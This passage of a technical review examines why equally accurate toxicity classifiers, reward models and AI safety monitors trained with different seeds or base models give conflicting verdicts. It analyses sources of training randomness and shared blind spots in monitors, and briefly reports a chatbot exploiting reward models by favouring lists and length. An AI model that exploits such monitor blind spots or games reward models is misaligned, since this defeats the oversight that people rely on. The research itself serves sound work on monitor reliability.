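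Between 42 and 59% of the sentences in each collection are toxic, far more than in a monitor's ordinary traffic. WikiDetox, a set of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, is closer to ordinary traffic, with 7.7% of its comments toxic. All 20 Jigsaw-trained classifiers together had a pairwise disagreement of 1.3% on it and an arbitrariness of 4.7%. The 40 ToxiGen-trained classifiers had 6.3% and 26.5% on the same comments, so a low rate of toxicity does not guarantee agreement. A more likely reason the Jigsaw-trained classifiers agreed is that WikiDetox is part of the Jigsaw data, so they had trained on similar comments and, in some cases, on the test comments themselves.

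### Which sentences the runs disagree on

Both recipes had high disagreement on Social Bias Frames, a collection of posts whose toxicity is mostly implied, with few slurs or swear words. Gomez and colleagues suggest that implied toxicity may lead to more arbitrary verdicts. Their other results make this doubtful, because ToxiGen also consists mostly of implied toxicity and had the lowest disagreement of the four collections under both recipes.

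Ambiguous sentences explain only part of the disagreement between classifiers. Gomez and colleagues tested this using datasets that record labels from several human annotators per sentence. They called a sentence clear if all its annotators gave the same label and unclear otherwise. The runs tended to disagree more on unclear sentences, although the training data gave only one final label per sentence and didn't show how the annotators had split. But the runs also disagreed often on clear sentences.

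However, unanimity is only weak evidence that a sentence is easy. ToxiGen and HateExplain have three annotators per sentence, and if 80% of people would call a sentence toxic, three random annotators will all call it toxic about half the time. In another collection, some sentences had only one annotator, so they counted as clear by definition. WikiDetox is a better test because it has between 8 and 46 annotators per comment. The Jigsaw-trained runs also disagreed more on its unclear comments, although they disagreed little overall.

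Arbitrariness also varied with the group a sentence was about, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. An early passage gives 38% for statements about race and 20% for misogynistic or misandrist ones. A later passage gives 35% for anti-LGBTQ speech and around 30% for misogynistic or misandrist speech under the ToxiGen recipe. Under the Jigsaw recipe, the same passage puts arbitrariness for racist speech at more than twice that for misogynistic or misandrist speech. The early figures match neither recipe, since 20% is well below 30% and 38% is less than twice 20%. Arbitrariness was lowest for misogynistic and misandrist speech in every passage, so the direction of the difference is probably right, but its size is uncertain.

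A difference of this kind also appears in much simpler models. On one dataset about violent reoffending, *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* reports conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people. That classifier predicts the future of the people in each group, whereas the groups in the toxicity study are the targets of the speech. High arbitrariness for anti-LGBTQ speech therefore means that LGBTQ people's protection from abuse depends more heavily on the seed. It may also affect LGBTQ authors, because classifiers sometimes wrongly flag a community's own slang as abuse.

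### The comparison with a judge who flips a coin

Gomez and colleagues argue that platforms violate human rights when they rely on such verdicts. They compare the classifier to a judge who flips a coin to decide whether a post stays up.

1. A restriction on speech must follow rules set out in advance, treat people impartially and be open to challenge.
2. The retrained classifiers are equally accurate, so a platform has no good reason to choose one over another.
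3. The classifiers differ only in their seed, so where they conflict, chance determines the verdict.
4. A judge who decides by chance breaks the requirement in the first premise, even when the ruling happens to be correct.

They conclude that a platform violates both freedom of expression and fair procedure in the 34% of cases where the runs conflict. They add that the platform hides the violation, because nobody can tell from a single classifier which of its verdicts another run would reverse.

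The first premise comes from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds states. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty does not apply directly to companies, but argue that national laws on platforms and international guidelines for business pass some of its duties on to them. Someone could accept the premise on moral grounds without deciding whether companies have those duties in law.

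Whether the second premise holds depends on how thoroughly the developer has tested the runs. Two classifiers with the same overall accuracy may score differently on the harder kind of test that D'Amour and colleagues used, which would be a good reason to choose the one that scores better. More testing would reduce the number of ties but probably never eliminate them.

The third premise, Gomez and colleagues' claim that the conflicts do not come from judges who interpret the law differently, is only partly right. A seed can lead a run to learn a different rule. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned one BERT model 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The largest pattern in how the scores differed between runs accounted for 22% of the variation, and at its extremes it followed gender stereotypes. Only some runs treated "man" and "nurse" as contradictory. Toxicity classifiers could plausibly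 differ in similar ways, although this experiment did not involve judging toxicity.

A coin is also flipped again for each case, whereas a deployed classifier gives the same post the same verdict every time. A closer comparison would be a court that picks one of 35 qualified judges once, by lottery, to hear all its cases. Two people who write identical posts are then treated alike, but if the judge has an odd prejudice, everyone it affects loses their case.

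The coin comparison also overstates how evenly the runs split. Pairwise disagreement is 8.3% over all sentences, and only the 34.2% with some dissent contribute to it. On those sentences, the average disagreement is therefore 8.3/34.2, or about 24%. If k of the 35 runs dissent from the others, the share of pairs that disagree is

2k(35 − k) / (35 × 34).

For k = 5 this is 25%, so a typical contested sentence has about five runs on one side and 30 on the other. Gomez and colleagues report the same split as 14% against 86%. For the Jigsaw recipe, the corresponding minority is between two and three of the 16 runs.

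The average could include some sentences that were split almost 50–50, but the two totals limit how many. The number would be greatest if every contested sentence had either a single dissenter or a 17-to-18 split. In that case, about 14% of all sentences would be split almost evenly and another 20% would have one dissenter. The actual share of near-even splits is probably lower than 14%.

Gomez and colleagues might answer that a lopsided split is still arbitrary, since they write that the violation lies in the randomness, "not the magnitude of the value". But that standard is too broad. If a platform trained a million classifiers and only one gave a different verdict on a post, the verdict on that post would count as arbitrary. Arbitrariness also rises with the number of runs, so almost every verdict might eventually be a violation. Elsewhere in the paper, they allow that someone might reasonably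 ignore a negligible minority. This concedes that the size of the split matters, which makes the 34% the wrong number to use.

A randomly chosen run disagrees with the majority of the others on 5 to 7% of sentences, calculated from the same totals. This number is more useful because in these cases a person could fairly blame the verdict on random variation in training.

Those people still have a complaint, and a lopsided split strengthens it. Suppose five of 35 runs flag a harmless post, and the platform happens to have deployed one of the five. The post's author can point out that the other 30 classifiers, equally good by the platform's own standard, would not have flagged it. Gomez and colleagues say that undue harm to an individual is a violation in itself, however many errors the same classifier avoids elsewhere. The platform could also have discovered the problem by training more runs,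 and might have avoided it by taking a majority vote among them.

This complaint, about a wrong verdict that the platform could have prevented, is more convincing than the objection to chance itself. If a post is abusive and 30 of the 35 runs would flag it, the person who wrote it has little to complain about. Ganesh and colleagues also point out that deliberate randomness can be useful. If every platform used the same classifier, a person it misjudged would be shut out everywhere, whereas differently trained classifiers would make different mistakes.

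### Larger models and other tasks

The toxicity classifiers were small even by the standards of 2024. Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, tested a model of similar size, RoBERTa-large (about 350 million parameters), and a larger one, Llama 3.2-3B (about 3.2 billion). They fine-tuned each model with ten random seeds on each of 12 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language-understanding tests, but none of the tasks is about safety.

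They trained all the weights of RoBERTa-large. For Llama they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, in this case about 2.3 million. They report consistency, the share of cases on which two runs give the same answer, averaged over all 45 pairs of runs. Subtracting it from 100% gives the pairwise disagreement. The table shows five of the tasks. The number after ± is the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds.

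| Task | RoBERTa-large: accuracy | RoBERTa-large: pairwise disagreement | Llama 3.2-3B: accuracy | Llama 3.2-3B: pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 95.6 ± 0.6% | 3.2% | 96.8 ± 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 92.0 ± 0.1% | 4.4% | 89.4 ± 0.1% | 3.4% |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 90.3 ± 0.9% | 7.1% | 84.0 ± 0.6% | 9.7% |
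| Does a word have the same sense in two sentences? (WiC) | 68.6 ± 2.8% | 19.6% | 68.7 ± 1.6% | 14.1% |
| Which of two options is the likelier cause or effect? (COPA) | 73.0 ± 16.8% | 35.1% | 84.2 ± 5.2% | 13.2% |

The question-matching task is the clearest example of models with similar accuracy giving different answers. Accuracy barely changed between seeds, yet two runs of RoBERTa-large disagreed on one in 23 question pairs.

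Some of the high disagreement figures evidently reflect training runs that failed to learn the task. On the cause-and-effect task, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, RoBERTa-large's accuracy has a standard deviation of almost 17 percentage points across runs. A developer would have discarded the failed runs. Their disagreement with the successful runs isn't predictive multiplicity, because the runs weren't equally accurate.

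Bui and colleagues conclude that Llama with LoRA had much steadier accuracy on most tasks but that its individual answers were not clearly more consistent. The second conclusion is debatable, since Llama was more consistent on eight of the 12 tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. We can't tell from this comparison whether model size explains the differences, because the two models also differ in design and in how many weights the training changed. Tasks with more training data tended to have higher consistency (a correlation of 0.43), but this could easily be chance, since only 11 tasks were compared.

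Neither Gomez and colleagues nor Bui and colleagues retrained a current guard model such as Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard, so their percentages are at best a rough guide to how such a model would behave. The Llama experiment suggests that disagreement persists even in models with a few billion parameters. Attackers also send guard models prompts unlike anything in their training data, and the training data does less to make two runs agree on such prompts.

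## Which parts of training change the verdicts

Gomez and colleagues used a single random seed to set both the starting weights of a toxicity classifier's final layer and the order of its training examples, so their figures can't show which of the two caused the disagreement between training runs. A developer who hopes to get steadier verdicts by holding one of them constant needs to know which one matters. Researchers have tried to separate the sources of randomness, mostly in image classifiers and in BERT, but none of those models was a safety monitor.

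### Starting weights

Only the weights that a developer adds to the base model can start at random. These include the weights in the classification head, the final layer that turns the base model's internal numbers into a score. BERT-large has 340 million weights, and a head for two labels adds 2,048, or 0.0006% of the total.

Such a small part can still affect all the others, because the training signal reaches the base model through the head. Let h be the vector that the base model passes to the head, w the head's weights, and σ(w·h) the resulting probability that a text is unsafe. For an example with label y (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), the gradient of the usual training loss with respect to h is

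(σ(w·h) − y) w.

The first update therefore pushes h along w, a random direction. From the first batch, two runs with different heads adjust the base model differently.

LoRA, which Bui and colleagues used for Llama, adds a product BA of two thin matrices to some of the base model's frozen weight matrices. The usual practice is to fill A with random numbers and B with zeros, so that the product is zero and the base model's internal numbers are unchanged at first. If G is the gradient with respect to the added product, one step of plain gradient descent with step size η changes the product from zero to

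−η G AᵀA.

An ordinary update would be −ηG. If A has eight rows, the factor AᵀA restricts the first update to combinations of eight random directions, and a different seed gives eight different directions.

Some monitors have no random starting weights. A guard model that writes its verdict as text can use its existing output layer. If the developer trains the model's weights directly, every run starts with the same weights, so differences between runs can only arise during training.

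### Data order and dropout

Suppose a run processes batch *a* and then batch *b*. For plain gradient descent, reversing the order changes the resulting weights by approximately

η² (H_b g_a − H_a g_b),

where g_a and g_b are the two gradients, and H_a and H_b describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. With a step size of 0.00002, η² is 0.0000000004, so a single swap has almost no effect by itself. It matters only if later updates amplify it.

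Dropout has a more direct effect. Two runs that switch off different units compute different gradients even from the same weights and the same batch, so the gap between their weights is proportional to the learning rate η rather than to η².

### Resampling the training data

Many training recipes split labelled examples at random into training and validation sets, so the seed may also determine which examples a monitor learns from. Researchers simulate collecting new data with the bootstrap, which samples from the training examples with replacement to make a new set of the same size and leaves out about 37% of them. If only a few examples show a rare kind of attack, one run may train on several of them and another on none.

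In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared resampling with the other sources of chance on five tasks: classifying photographs, marking out objects in images, judging the sentiment of film reviews (using BERT), deciding whether one sentence implies another (also using BERT), and predicting whether a protein fragment binds to an immune molecule. For each source, they trained 200 models while keeping the other sources fixed. Resampling caused the most variance in measured performance. Initialisation generally caused less than half as much, about the same as data order.

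This doesn't show that new data flips more verdicts than a new seed. Bouthillier and colleagues measured performance, not how many verdicts flipped, and they tested each model on the examples left out of its own bootstrap sample, so the test set changed too. Even without retraining, the accuracy of a classifier that is right on 90% of cases would have a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points across random test sets of 1,000 cases. They found that this kind of calculation roughly matched the variation from resampling on their three classification tasks, so much of that variation probably came from the choice of test cases. To measure the effect on verdicts, a researcher would train on different resamples and count the flips on one fixed test set.

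The same study repeated the search for good training settings, such as the step size, 20 times with each of several search methods. On average, repeating the search caused about as much variation as changing the starting weights. A developer who reruns the search before every retraining adds that variation as well.

### Hardware arithmetic

Even when every seed is fixed, rounding can differ between runs because a GPU may add numbers in a different order. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) measured a 0.003% difference in the output of one operation from cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network routines. These differences can grow during training. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues held everything else constant across five runs on a GPU, the weights diverged within 100 steps and the finished image classifiers had substantial churn. On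 a CPU, they could reduce churn to zero.

The same seed can produce different random numbers on a different type of GPU. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports a test of the same PyTorch function and seed on five GPU models. All five produced identical lists of random integers up to a length of 40,960, but at 40,961 an older GPU produced different numbers. A developer who reuses a seed on new hardware may therefore get different starting weights or a different shuffle. Bouthillier and colleagues also saw results change with the GPU model and the version of PyTorch. They could not make their image-segmentation training exactly repeatable, even with every seed fixed.

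### Training every combination of seeds

A researcher can measure how much each source contributes by training a model for every combination of several initialisations and several data orders, which is called a factorial design. Three of each gives nine runs and 36 pairs of runs. Nine pairs share an initialisation, nine share a data order and 18 share neither. Training each combination twice adds pairs that share both, and any disagreement within those pairs must come from something else, such as dropout or GPU arithmetic.

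The smallest version of the experiment trains four monitors, one for each combination of two initialisations (A and B) and two data orders (1 and 2). Suppose the developer has turned off dropout and made the hardware deterministic, so that two runs with the same initialisation and data order always give the same verdicts. The developer then runs all four monitors on the same 1,000 transcripts.

| Number of transcripts | Run A1 | Run A2 | Run B1 | Run B2 |
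|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | flag | flag | pass | pass |
| 10 | flag | pass | flag | pass |
| 10 | flag | pass | pass | pass |
| 10 | pass | flag | pass | pass |
| 10 | pass | pass | flag | pass |
| 10 | pass | pass | pass | flag |
| 930 | same verdict | same verdict | same verdict | same verdict |

Runs A1 and A2 share an initialisation and disagree on 30 transcripts, so changing only the order gives a churn of 3%. Runs A1 and B1 share an order and disagree on 40, or 4%. Runs A1 and B2 share neither, and they disagree on 50, or 5%. (The other pair of each kind gives the same result.)

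Adding the separate effects of initialisation and order would have predicted 7%. This is too high because of the 40 transcripts that only one run flags, whose verdicts depend on the combination of initialisation and order. Any two runs disagree on 20 of these transcripts, whether the runs differ in one seed or both, so adding the two effects counts 40 disagreements instead of 20.

The churn of 5% therefore has three parts. Initialisation alone accounts for 5 − 3 = 2%, order alone for 5 − 4 = 1%, and their combination for 3 + 4 − 5 = 2%. With real runs, a researcher would average over many pairs of each kind before subtracting. The method works because churn equals the average squared difference between verdicts coded as 0 and 1, so it can be split into parts as a variance can.

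The code also has to vary what the researcher intends to vary. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports results over three seeds for a model that processes images and text, but discloses that the seed was never passed to the program that shuffled the data, so the examples came in the same order in all three runs.

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the whole of BERT-large on three small tasks, using every combination of 25 initialisations of the head and 25 data orders, for 625 runs per task. On a larger task they used 15 of each, for 225 runs. The table shows the standard deviation of the validation score, in points out of 100. Where only one factor varies, the standard deviation is averaged over all the fixed values of the other.

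| Task | Only order varies | Only initialisation varies | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Does one sentence imply another? (RTE) | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 9.0 | 9.5 | 10.1 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST) | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Fixing only initialisation or only order barely reduced the spread. If the two had made equal and separate contributions, fixing either would have reduced the standard deviation on the paraphrase task from 6.1 to about 4.3. Most of the variation must therefore come from their combination, or from other randomness that the two seeds didn't control.

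Some runs on the three small tasks failed to learn and did little better than always giving the most common answer, which explains part of the large spread there. Dodge and colleagues measured scores rather than verdicts, so the table is only indirect evidence about churn.

The paper argues that some seeds are better than others, and cites one initialisation that came first on two tasks, second on another and third on the fourth. Its statistical test finds a significant difference between the best and worst seeds on every task. But those seeds were chosen after the results were known, which exaggerates the significance. Twenty-five seeds form 300 pairs, and only two of the eight comparisons would remain significant after a strict correction for that number (105 pairs for the film reviews).

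### A change of one bit

Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that could produce the full amount of disagreement. They trained a 14-layer classifier to about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each source of chance, they trained it 100 times, varying only that source.

| What varied between runs | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|
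| Starting weights | 10.7% |
| Data order | 10.6% |
| Random cropping and flipping of training images | 10.7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 10.5% |
| All of these | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 10.6% |

For the last row, they changed one randomly chosen weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs that differed only in this way, the accuracies were 25.74% and 25.56% after one pass through the training data, and 41.27% and 30.85% after three. Both runs ended at about 90% accuracy but produced different classifiers.

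This happens because training is unstable. A tiny difference in the weights changes the next gradient, which changes the weights a little more, and over thousands of updates the gap grows until the two runs disagree about as much as unrelated runs do. Adding another source of randomness can't make them disagree much more.

That is why the disagreement from each source doesn't sum to the total. In terms of the factorial example, almost all the disagreement comes from the combination of sources, roughly 10.7 + 10.6 − 10.7 = 10.6%. This is approximate because Summers and Dinneen did not train every combination of seeds, and their runs with everything varied also included random cropping and GPU noise. They did repeat some experiments with other fixed seeds and reached the same general conclusions.

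An experiment that fixes only some sources of randomness is easy to misinterpret. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) found that the accuracy of image classifiers had a standard deviation of 0.02 with fixed seeds and 0.027 with different seeds, and concluded that GPU noise matters more than initialisation and data order. But someone who made the GPU deterministic and varied only the initialisation might also find nearly the full spread, and could just as reasonably claim that initialisation matters most. A developer who fixes the starting weights and data order but leaves the GPU noise in place may barely reduce the variation between runs.

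The same effect appears in other networks. Changing one bit gave a disagreement of 20.6% in a larger image classifier, compared with 20.7% when everything varied. In a small language model that predicts the next word, the figures were 17.7% and 17.4%. Evidence from pretraining is consistent with this. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that varying one of the two seeds gave nearly as much variation in loss as varying both. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) found that success depended on the combination of initialisation and data order.

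Simple models are an exception. A linear classifier has no hidden layers, and its training loss has a single lowest value. On the same photographs, changing one bit of a linear classifier's starting weights flipped no predictions. Different starting weights produced 0.5% disagreement, and varying everything produced 5.5%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the one-bit change to a classifier with 99% accuracy produced 0.30% disagreement, about half the 0.56% from varying everything.

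The length of training matters too. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 by multiplying one starting weight by 1.001. After 128 passes through the data, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of images, almost the same as the 5.19% for networks with different seeds. In short runs, pairs that differed only in that one weight disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5% of images, while pairs with different seeds disagreed on about 8.5%. It also mattered more in short runs which source of randomness varied. With four passes, varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.38 points, compared with 0.45 when everything varied. With 64 passes, the figures were 0.158 and 0.160.

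This matters for monitors because fine-tuning is usually short. On the paraphrase task, Dodge and colleagues made three passes through about 3,700 sentence pairs in batches of 16, or roughly 700 updates. Jordan's four-pass runs had 400 updates and his 64-pass runs had 6,400. The models and step sizes differed too much for an exact comparison, but a monitor's fine-tuning may be too brief for a one-bit change to produce the full disagreement. Fixing the monitor's starting weights could then help a little. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that fixing the initialisation of their image classifiers reduced churn, while fixing only the data order did not.

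### Differences in accuracy that come from the test set

Deploying the highest-scoring of several training runs may not give a developer a better monitor. Jordan trained a CIFAR-10 image classifier 60,000 times. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and some runs exceeded 95%. He then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of the runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other, so their apparent advantage came almost entirely from the particular images they were tested on.

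The reason is that flips in opposite directions mostly cancel. For a case with vote share p, a run flags it with probability p, so whether the run is right has a variance of p(1 − p). Suppose that a mistake on one case tells us nothing about whether the same run makes a mistake on another. The variance of accuracy on n test cases is then

(1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = churn / (2n),

because the churn expected on each case is 2p(1 − p). In the earlier example, two monitors gave opposite verdicts on 1.28% of 10,000 transcripts. The formula gives a standard deviation of just 0.08 percentage points in accuracy, so 128 flips could easily leave the overall accuracy almost unchanged.

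For the 100 harmful transcripts, where churn was 30%, the standard deviation is 3.9 points. So a monitor that catches 84 attacks isn't necessarily better at catching attacks in general than one from another run that catches 80.

To estimate how much true accuracy varies between runs, Jordan subtracts the variance this formula gives from the observed variance and applies a small correction for sample size. True accuracy means accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar cases. Accuracy in his CIFAR-10 runs had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points on the test set, but the estimate for true accuracy was 0.033 points. The classifiers were almost equally accurate, even though pairs of them disagreed on about one image in 20.

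The assumption that mistakes are independent held up well on these photographs, and only a few pairs of very similar images clearly violated it. It may be less accurate for monitors, because a safety test set can contain dozens of variants of the same attack, and a run that misses one is likely to miss the others. Such a run may really be worse at catching that attack.

Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and the larger BERT-large 1,000 times each on the paraphrase task. BERT-base's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set but an estimated 0.21 points in true accuracy. The 15% of BERT-base runs that did best on validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on the test data. For BERT-large, the standard deviations were 2.24 points on the test set and an estimated 2.08 points in true accuracy. Most of its variation was therefore in true accuracy, and runs that did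 well on validation data also tended to do well on the test. Training several times and keeping the best run, as Dodge and colleagues recommend, produces a better classifier with BERT-large, but with BERT-base it mostly selects a run that suits the validation data. Jordan doesn't explain why BERT-large is less stable, so a developer can't infer from a monitor's size alone whether keeping the best run would improve it.

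Real differences between runs also appear when the test cases are unlike the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The estimated standard deviation in true accuracy between runs was 0.034 percentage points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that, in other networks, initialisation and data order did not affect accuracy on familiar data but affected it about equally on unfamiliar data. These results support comparing runs on unfamiliar cases, as D'Amour and colleagues did with their harder tests. However, the run that does best in such a comparison may not do best against every new attack, since Jordan found almost no correlation between accuracy on sketches and accuracy on photographs of objects in unusual settings.

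### When starting weights matter more

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (September 2026) found that different sources of randomness in training had clearly different effects. They trained sets of 100 networks in which only the starting weights, only the data order or only the dropout choices varied, and other sets in which all three varied. Small networks with two hidden layers were trained on three tables of numerical data: sound measurements of spoken letters, handwritten digits and simulated waveforms. Networks with 20 layers classified photographs from CIFAR-10 and pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

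From each set, they kept the networks whose accuracy was within a chosen distance of the best, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points, and measured arbitrariness, which they call ambiguity. On the numerical data, ambiguity was generally highest when the starting weights varied, and lower when only the order or the dropout choices varied. Set size can't explain this difference, because ambiguity tends to rise with the number of models, and more networks usually passed the accuracy filter in the order and dropout sets. When all three factors varied, ambiguity was close to the level for starting weights alone.

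The source of randomness made much less difference on the image datasets. Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST it typically stayed below 20%, and the results for the different sources nearly overlapped.

The results for numerical data seem to conflict with those of Summers and Dinneen, who found that every source of randomness had about the same effect. The difference may come from the step size, which was 0.001 for the numerical data and 0.1 for the images. Jordan cites earlier work in which data order mattered less than initialisation when the step size was too small. But Apicella and colleagues used different networks for the two kinds of data, so we can't tell from their experiment what caused the difference.

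Another weakness of the design is that every run with fixed starting weights used the same seed, so each comparison rests on a single starting network. For the waveforms, with batches of 32, average accuracy was 84.5% when the starting weights varied and 83.2% when only the order did. For the handwritten digits, the corresponding figures were 95.4% and 95.8%. The fixed starting network was probably slightly worse than average for the waveforms and slightly better for the digits. Repeating the experiment with several fixed starting networks, as in a factorial design, would show how much the level of ambiguity also depends on the starting network chosen.

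All these networks started entirely from random weights. In a fine-tuned monitor, nearly all the starting weights come from the base model and are the same in every run, so the large effect of initialisation seen with the numerical data may not occur there.

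## How much depends on the pretrained model underneath

Replacing a monitor's base model is a bigger change than repeating its fine-tuning, because pretraining is also a training run with random starting weights and a random data order. Developers sometimes have to replace the base model. A company that replaces a chatbot, for example, has to train probes for the new one, but it can keep a text classifier's old base model for as long as it likes.

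Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish between an artifact, meaning one set of pretrained weights, and the procedure that produced it. Most published findings about BERT concern a single artifact that Google released. To study the procedure, the team pretrained BERT-Base 25 times with different starting weights and data orders. The original BERT scored higher than all 25 at identifying matching questions and lower at answering questions. Small differences in the training setup may explain some of this, but the result shows that it is risky to judge a procedure from a single artifact.

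### Why monitors on the same base model share mistakes

Suppose a monitor computes its score as w·h(x), where h(x) is the vector that a frozen base model produces for text x, and w is a set of learned weights. The scores of two texts *a* and *b* can differ by only so much:

|w·h(a) − w·h(b)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖h(a) − h(b)‖.

If the base model gives nearly the same vector to a gardener's question about pesticide and a veiled request for help with a poisoning, every monitor built on it will give the two texts nearly the same score, unless the monitor's weights are very large. Retraining w with another seed doesn't help. Fine-tuning the base model can separate the two vectors, but only if something in the training data rewards the distinction. Another base model might already separate them.

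The effect on disagreement follows from the vote shares. For a base model B, let q_B be the fraction of fine-tuning runs on B that flag a given case. Two runs on B disagree with probability 2q_B(1 − q_B). Two runs on independently pretrained base models disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the average of q_B over all base models. Averaging the first probability over base models and subtracting it from the second gives

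disagreement across base models = disagreement within a base model + 2 Var(q_B).

Suppose that for half of all base models, 95% of the monitors trained from them flag a particular transcript, and for the other half, 5% do. Two monitors trained from the same base model would then disagree 9.5% of the time, while two trained from independently pretrained base models would disagree 50% of the time. A developer who retrained ten times from one base model would usually see nine or ten identical verdicts and might conclude that the verdict is reproducible. No number of extra runs from that base model would reveal how much verdicts vary across base models.

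Shared mistakes can also come from the fine-tuning data, which stay the same when the base model changes. Separating the two causes requires an experiment that changes the pretraining run and keeps everything else fixed.

### Reward models with five pretraining seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google ran such an experiment on reward models in *Helping or Herding?* (December 2023). They pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, using a different random seed each time. The seed determined the starting weights and which part of a large web corpus the model saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. The tasks included scoring summaries of Reddit posts and scoring a chatbot's answers for helpfulness. These models judged quality rather than safety, but a safety monitor can have the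 same design.

The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out examples of the kind they were trained on, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points on these two tasks. Eisenstein and colleagues then had each model pick the best of several new responses to the same prompt. The table shows how often two reward models picked the same response.

| Task and model size | Best of 2: same pretraining run | Best of 2: different runs | Best of 16: same pretraining run | Best of 16: different runs |
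|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 90.4% | 81.1% | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 88.6% | 78.0% | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.9% | 78.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 88.5% | 80.5% | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 87.4% | 81.0% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 86.0% | 81.2% | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. That test is demanding because 16 responses usually include several near-ties. Choosing between two responses is closer to a monitor's yes-or-no verdict. On that task, reward models disagreed 19 to 22% of the time when they came from different pretraining runs and 10 to 14% when they shared one. Changing only the fine-tuning seed therefore produced between half and three quarters of the disagreement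 seen across pretraining runs. That share grew with model size, because larger reward models built on the same base model disagreed more often.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summarising model to score highly on one of the reward models and, at regular intervals, compared how pairs of reward models ranked its outputs. The rank correlation was also substantially lower for pairs from different pretraining runs than for pairs from the same run. It fell as the summarising model's training went on, especially when that model was allowed to move far from its starting point, because its outputs became less like the examples the reward models were trained on.

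The scores also show how much error reward models share. A reward model with 3 billion parameters gave randomly chosen summaries an average score of 0.67, and the summaries it rated best out of 64 an average of 2.88. Some of that increase is real quality and some is the reward model's own error, since picking the highest score favours summaries that it overrates. Other reward models built on the same base model gave the selected summaries an average of 2.63, and reward models built on base models from other pretraining runs gave them 2.35. If 2.35 is close to the true quality, reward models on the same base model repeated about half of the overrating.

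Even 2.35 may be too high, because all five pretraining runs shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot on the average score of five reward models, one from each pretraining run, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the original data to about 50%. Summaries doubled in length. All five reward models had evidently learned to overvalue the same features. Using several pretraining runs can therefore expose mistakes that depend on the run, but not mistakes that the data or the general design cause every time.

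### Ten reward heads on one frozen model

Models that share a base can still disagree. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained Gemma-2B-IT, a Google chat model with about 2 billion parameters, as a reward model. They then froze it, attached nine more heads of 2,048 weights each, and trained all ten heads on the same preference data. On each of four test collections, including one about safety, the ten scores for a response had a median variance above 3.81, or a standard deviation of about 2 points.

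The gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses varied from head to head, so the heads differed by more than a harmless constant offset. How often two heads preferred different responses is unknown, because that depends on the average gap, which is also unknown.

The heads may not have trained for long enough. Every batch went to all ten, so data order can't explain the variation. As with other linear classifiers, long training should bring the heads to nearly the same scores. But Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan made only 2,060 updates, with a step size that began at 0.00001 and shrank towards zero. With their optimiser, these settings let a weight move by roughly 0.01 in total. Common defaults give the starting weights a typical size of 0.01 to 0.02, so the trained heads probably still reflected much of their random starting weights. A developer who sees this much variation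 between heads on a frozen model should train for longer before attributing it to the data or the base model.

### 150 language models with the same safety training

The most detailed evidence on pretraining comes from chat models' refusals. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used DataDecide, a public collection of models that includes three pretraining runs of a 1-billion-parameter model on each of 25 datasets. They gave each of these 75 base models the same safety training twice, with different seeds, producing 150 models. The seed changed only the order of the safety-training examples, because this training used no dropout and added no randomly initialised weights.

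Each model gave 20 answers to each of 3,212 prompts designed to get harmful help from a chatbot. A fixed guard model, WildGuard, classified each answer as a refusal or not. Chang and colleagues compared two models by correlating their non-refusal rates across prompts.

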